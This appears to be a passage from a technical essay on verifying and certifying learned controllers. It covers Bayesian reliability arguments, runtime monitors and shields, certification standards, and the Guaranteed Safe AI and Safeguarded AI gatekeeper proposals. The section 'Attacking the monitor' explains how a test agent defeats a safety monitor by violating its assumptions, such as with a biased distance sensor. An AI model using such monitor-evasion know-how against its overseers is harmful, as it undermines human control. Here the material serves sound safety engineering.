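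A single failure invalidates the argument, since a perfect controller can't fail. In the first calculation, the expected failure rate would rise from 5.5 in a million back to 1 in 1,000. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the cause.

### Where the 90 per cent could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for the initial confidence. The first is the record of similar products the same organisation built in the same way. Because a product that has never failed may still contain a fault, they allow the assessor to replace "never fails" with a very low failure rate. The second source is experience of how many faults the verification steps usually catch, though they acknowledge that little general evidence of this kind is available.

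A 90 per cent probability of perfection might be defensible for a short, hand-written braking program with a proof and well-measured brakes. It would be hard to defend for TaxiNet, where the proof covers only images that a generator can produce. The probability is zero for the original ACAS Xu networks, because Bak and Tran found collisions even under assumptions that favour the system.

Littlewood and Strigini have since extended the method with Xingyu Zhao and others. Because automated cars sometimes crash, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) replaces perfection with an engineering goal. In its example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the claim to be demonstrated is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles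 in 2013.

| Confidence before road testing that the goal has been met | Miles without a fatality needed for 95 per cent confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Classical calculation, which uses no prior confidence | 275 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 10 per cent | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues would base the 90 per cent mainly on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify these in the usual ways. Strong prior evidence reduces the required driving by about 200 million miles, but the remaining 69 million is still far more than most developers can drive before every software update. The method also can't support any claim stronger than the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives.

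Conservative estimates can also improve probabilistic models. The TaxiNet Markov chain assigned zero probability to errors that nobody had observed. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate the probabilities of catastrophic failures from failure-free runs, then uses these estimates in the model checker.

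### Why a learned search can't supply the 3,000 tests

These calculations assume that the tests follow the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations the system will meet in use. The chance of passing 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ only if each test has the same one-in-1,000 chance of failure as a real demand.

An adaptive test agent is designed to depart from the distribution of real demands, so 3,000 passes on its unusually hard tests don't necessarily count for more than 3,000 passes on ordinary ones. Suppose a car fails when the sun is low, which accounts for one real demand in 1,000, and the agent only runs tests in which another vehicle cuts in at noon. A car with this fault would pass every test, so passing them gives no reason to think the fault is absent.

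*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* argues that much current testing of automated cars leaves the remaining risk unknown, even if engineers test every scenario on a list, because the list doesn't show how often each scenario occurs. The paper adds that finding more bugs may not make a system much safer. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding many such faults through a search may improve safety less than finding one frequent cause of failure through ordinary driving.

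Results from a large language model, a different kind of system, illustrate the size of this effect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. The same model's expected score would be 87 per cent if nine in ten questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, but 59 per cent if those proportions were reversed.

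Engineers can sometimes correct for the difference by reweighting the runs, as with the trained traffic. An unweighted search can instead raise the initial confidence. Suppose that it would find a failure in four out of five faulty controllers. If it finds none in this one, the assessor's confidence rises from 90 per cent to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 97.8 per cent.

After 3,000 failure-free tests that follow the operational profile, the cautious expected failure rate is then 2.7 in a million instead of 13. This calculation uses the proof, the search and the random tests, each for a different purpose. Its weak point is the assumption that the search finds four out of five faults. Engineers could estimate this share by planting faults in copies of the controller and counting how many the search finds, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

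The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that failures often cluster, for example because a car stays in difficult driving conditions for some time. Suppose a faulty controller still fails on one demand in 1,000 on average, but its failures come in runs of about 100. A new run then starts only about once in 100,000 demands, so the controller has a 97 per cent chance of passing 3,000 consecutive tests. Passing them raises the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 90.3 per cent, and the expected failure rate is 97 in a million, compared with 5.5 in a million if the tests were independent.

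Salako and Zhao show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation. They also show that unless the assessor has enough confidence before testing begins, even a long series of successes will eventually reduce confidence that the system is reliable enough.

### A proved fallback for an unproved controller

Engineers can avoid proving a complicated controller safe by adding a runtime monitor, which watches the running system and switches to a simpler, proved fallback controller when necessary. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. At every control cycle, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if the complicated controller ran for one more cycle. If not, the fallback takes over.

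The braking car from the beginning shows how this works. At 20 m/s, with half a second between decisions, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of at least 5 m/s², the car needs a gap of 54.35 metres. The monitor lets a neural controller drive while the gap is larger than the formula requires, and otherwise applies the brakes. The neural controller can be any size, because the proof covers whatever it does within the acceleration limit.

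The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The sensors measure the state accurately enough.
- The vehicle and its surroundings behave as the model allows.
- The monitor and the switch work, and they act in time.
- The system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.

The programs that Zhu and colleagues verified can serve as such fallbacks for neural controllers, and the safe regions of ACAS X could support a similar check in flight.

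A shield corrects individual actions instead of handing over control. Engineers write a finite model of the surroundings and a safety rule in temporal logic, and a program computes the winning set for that rule, as in Graebener's road tests. When the controller proposes an action that could lead outside the set, the shield replaces it with a safe one. With reinforcement learning, a shield can also prevent unsafe actions during training. The model must include everything that might happen in the surroundings, and it grows quickly with the number of other vehicles or people.

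ModelPlex, by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, addresses the possibility that the model is wrong. It takes a model proved safe in KeYmaera and derives conditions that a program can check while the system runs. Some conditions test whether the model allows the controller's decision. Others compare successive measurements to test whether the model allows the motion between them. If the car slows at only 4 m/s² when braking in the model is always at least 5 m/s², the check fails and an emergency action can begin.

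ModelPlex detects the weak brakes only after the car has started to brake, which may be too late. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 65.4 metres to stop, but the monitor may not have triggered braking until the gap was 54.5 metres. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Engineers would need to measure the road's grip earlier or assume weaker brakes from the start.

### Attacking the monitor

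A test agent can look for such cases by violating the monitor's assumptions. Engineers can reward the agent only for crashes that happen while every condition the monitor checks still appears to hold. In the car example, the agent could make the road wet or add an error to the distance sensor's reading. If the sensor reads 54.5 metres when the true gap is 51.5, the monitor does not intervene. With the worst permitted acceleration, the car then hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. Adaptive stress testing would also favour likely disturbances, which would help engineers decide which assumption to correct first.

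An agent could also look for false alarms. These matter because a fallback can itself be dangerous, for instance when a car brakes hard in front of a lorry for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby analyse missed dangers and false alarms separately. For missed dangers, they give

failure rate ≤ M + F × p,

where F is the rate at which the main controller breaks a safety requirement, p the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M the rate of failures from parts that the two share. If the controller breaks a requirement once in 10,000 hours and p is 1 in 1,000, the product is one failure in 10 million hours. But if both use a sensor that fails dangerously once in a million hours, M is ten times as large as the product. More work on proving the monitor would then bring little benefit.

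Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents in which a monitor worked as designed but was unhelpful. In one, American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the monitoring system treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The system reset part of the electronics, which blanked the flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor correctly applied the 40-degree-per-second limit would have succeeded without revealing this problem, but a search that included stalls might have found it.

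In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One was still running but couldn't send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety case, such as how the fuel is distributed, because software can meet its requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

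*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the part of the monitor that decides whether to intervene, because it could make that part impossible to verify. In the template's example, a learned sensor still supplies measurements to the monitor, so the safety case also needs evidence about that sensor.

### What certifiers accept

Formal methods have had an official role in verifying conventional aircraft software since 2011. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, explain that a supplement to DO-178C, the standard for safety-critical airborne software, accepts model checking and theorem proving as verification methods. Simulation needs more justification, because a developer who wants credit for simulated tests has to show that the simulator is a trustworthy replica of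 the system and its surroundings.

Eder and colleagues propose combining proofs for each software module with tests of the whole system, in a way they believe could fit the standards. For each module, engineers group inputs that lead to the same behaviour and generate a complete test suite, which every correct program passes and every faulty program fails. As in black-box checking, this requires a limit on the number of states the program can have. Certification requires access to the source code, so engineers can check that limit by analysing the program, and passing the suite then amounts to a proof that the module is correct. Test agents run the whole system in many simulations at once and decide during each run what to try next. Some tests still use the real vehicle. The proposal comes from a position paper that uses an autonomous freight train as its example, so it doesn't show that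 a certifier would accept the method.

Aviation guidelines also recognise monitors. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a developer can meet Level A, the highest level of assurance, with a main system built to Level C and a monitor built to Level A. This approach could be useful for learned controllers, although the guidelines were written for conventional software.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and calls for evidence about the training data and the trained model as well as the code. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. It has also studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace, using a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts and is similar to the networks in the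 verification contest.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The standard, still a draft in 2025, concentrates on models that are trained in advance and don't change in service, so it would not cover a controller that keeps learning in flight.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a framework for the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence from development, testing and operation. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and is built around a safety case for the whole product. Both let manufacturers choose their methods, so formal proof is optional. Under UL 4600, a manufacturer that relies on simulation has to argue that the results are valid for the real vehicle.

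### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which would extend this kind of argument from controllers to general AI systems. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a specified harm.

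The stop-sign proof has the same structure on a very small scale. The world model is the equations of motion, the specification is that the car must not pass the sign, and the verifier is KeYmaera. For a general AI system, the world model would have to cover everything the system's outputs might affect, including how people respond to them.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. Andrew Dickson argued in an August 2024 essay that a proof is about symbols, so it supports a strong claim about the world only if the symbols describe the world accurately. Engineers can describe a braking car well enough, but nobody has a comparable model of the human body or a society. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions to make a prediction. Dickson therefore expects formal verification to give much weaker protection against the most serious AI dangers than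 its advocates hope.

The proposal doesn't require a complete model of the world. The model can include uncertainty, for instance by allowing a range of outcomes where the science is unsettled, and AI systems could help people write and check it. According to the proposal, testing alone can't give the high confidence that very capable systems will need, because testers can't try every situation in advance.

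Allowing for uncertainty in the world model works like giving a braking model a range of decelerations, and it is effective as long as the truth lies within the range. Littlewood and Rushby's term C accounts for the possibility that it doesn't. If assessors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model omits a serious danger, and cautiously assume that the omission would lead to harm, the total risk can't fall below 1 per cent, however strong the proof is. Reducing that doubt requires evidence from outside the model, and for a general system even the operational profile is hard to establish.

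The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, initially directed by Dalrymple, to develop the idea. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. The planned applications were narrower than general AI and included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains, where engineers already have mathematical models.
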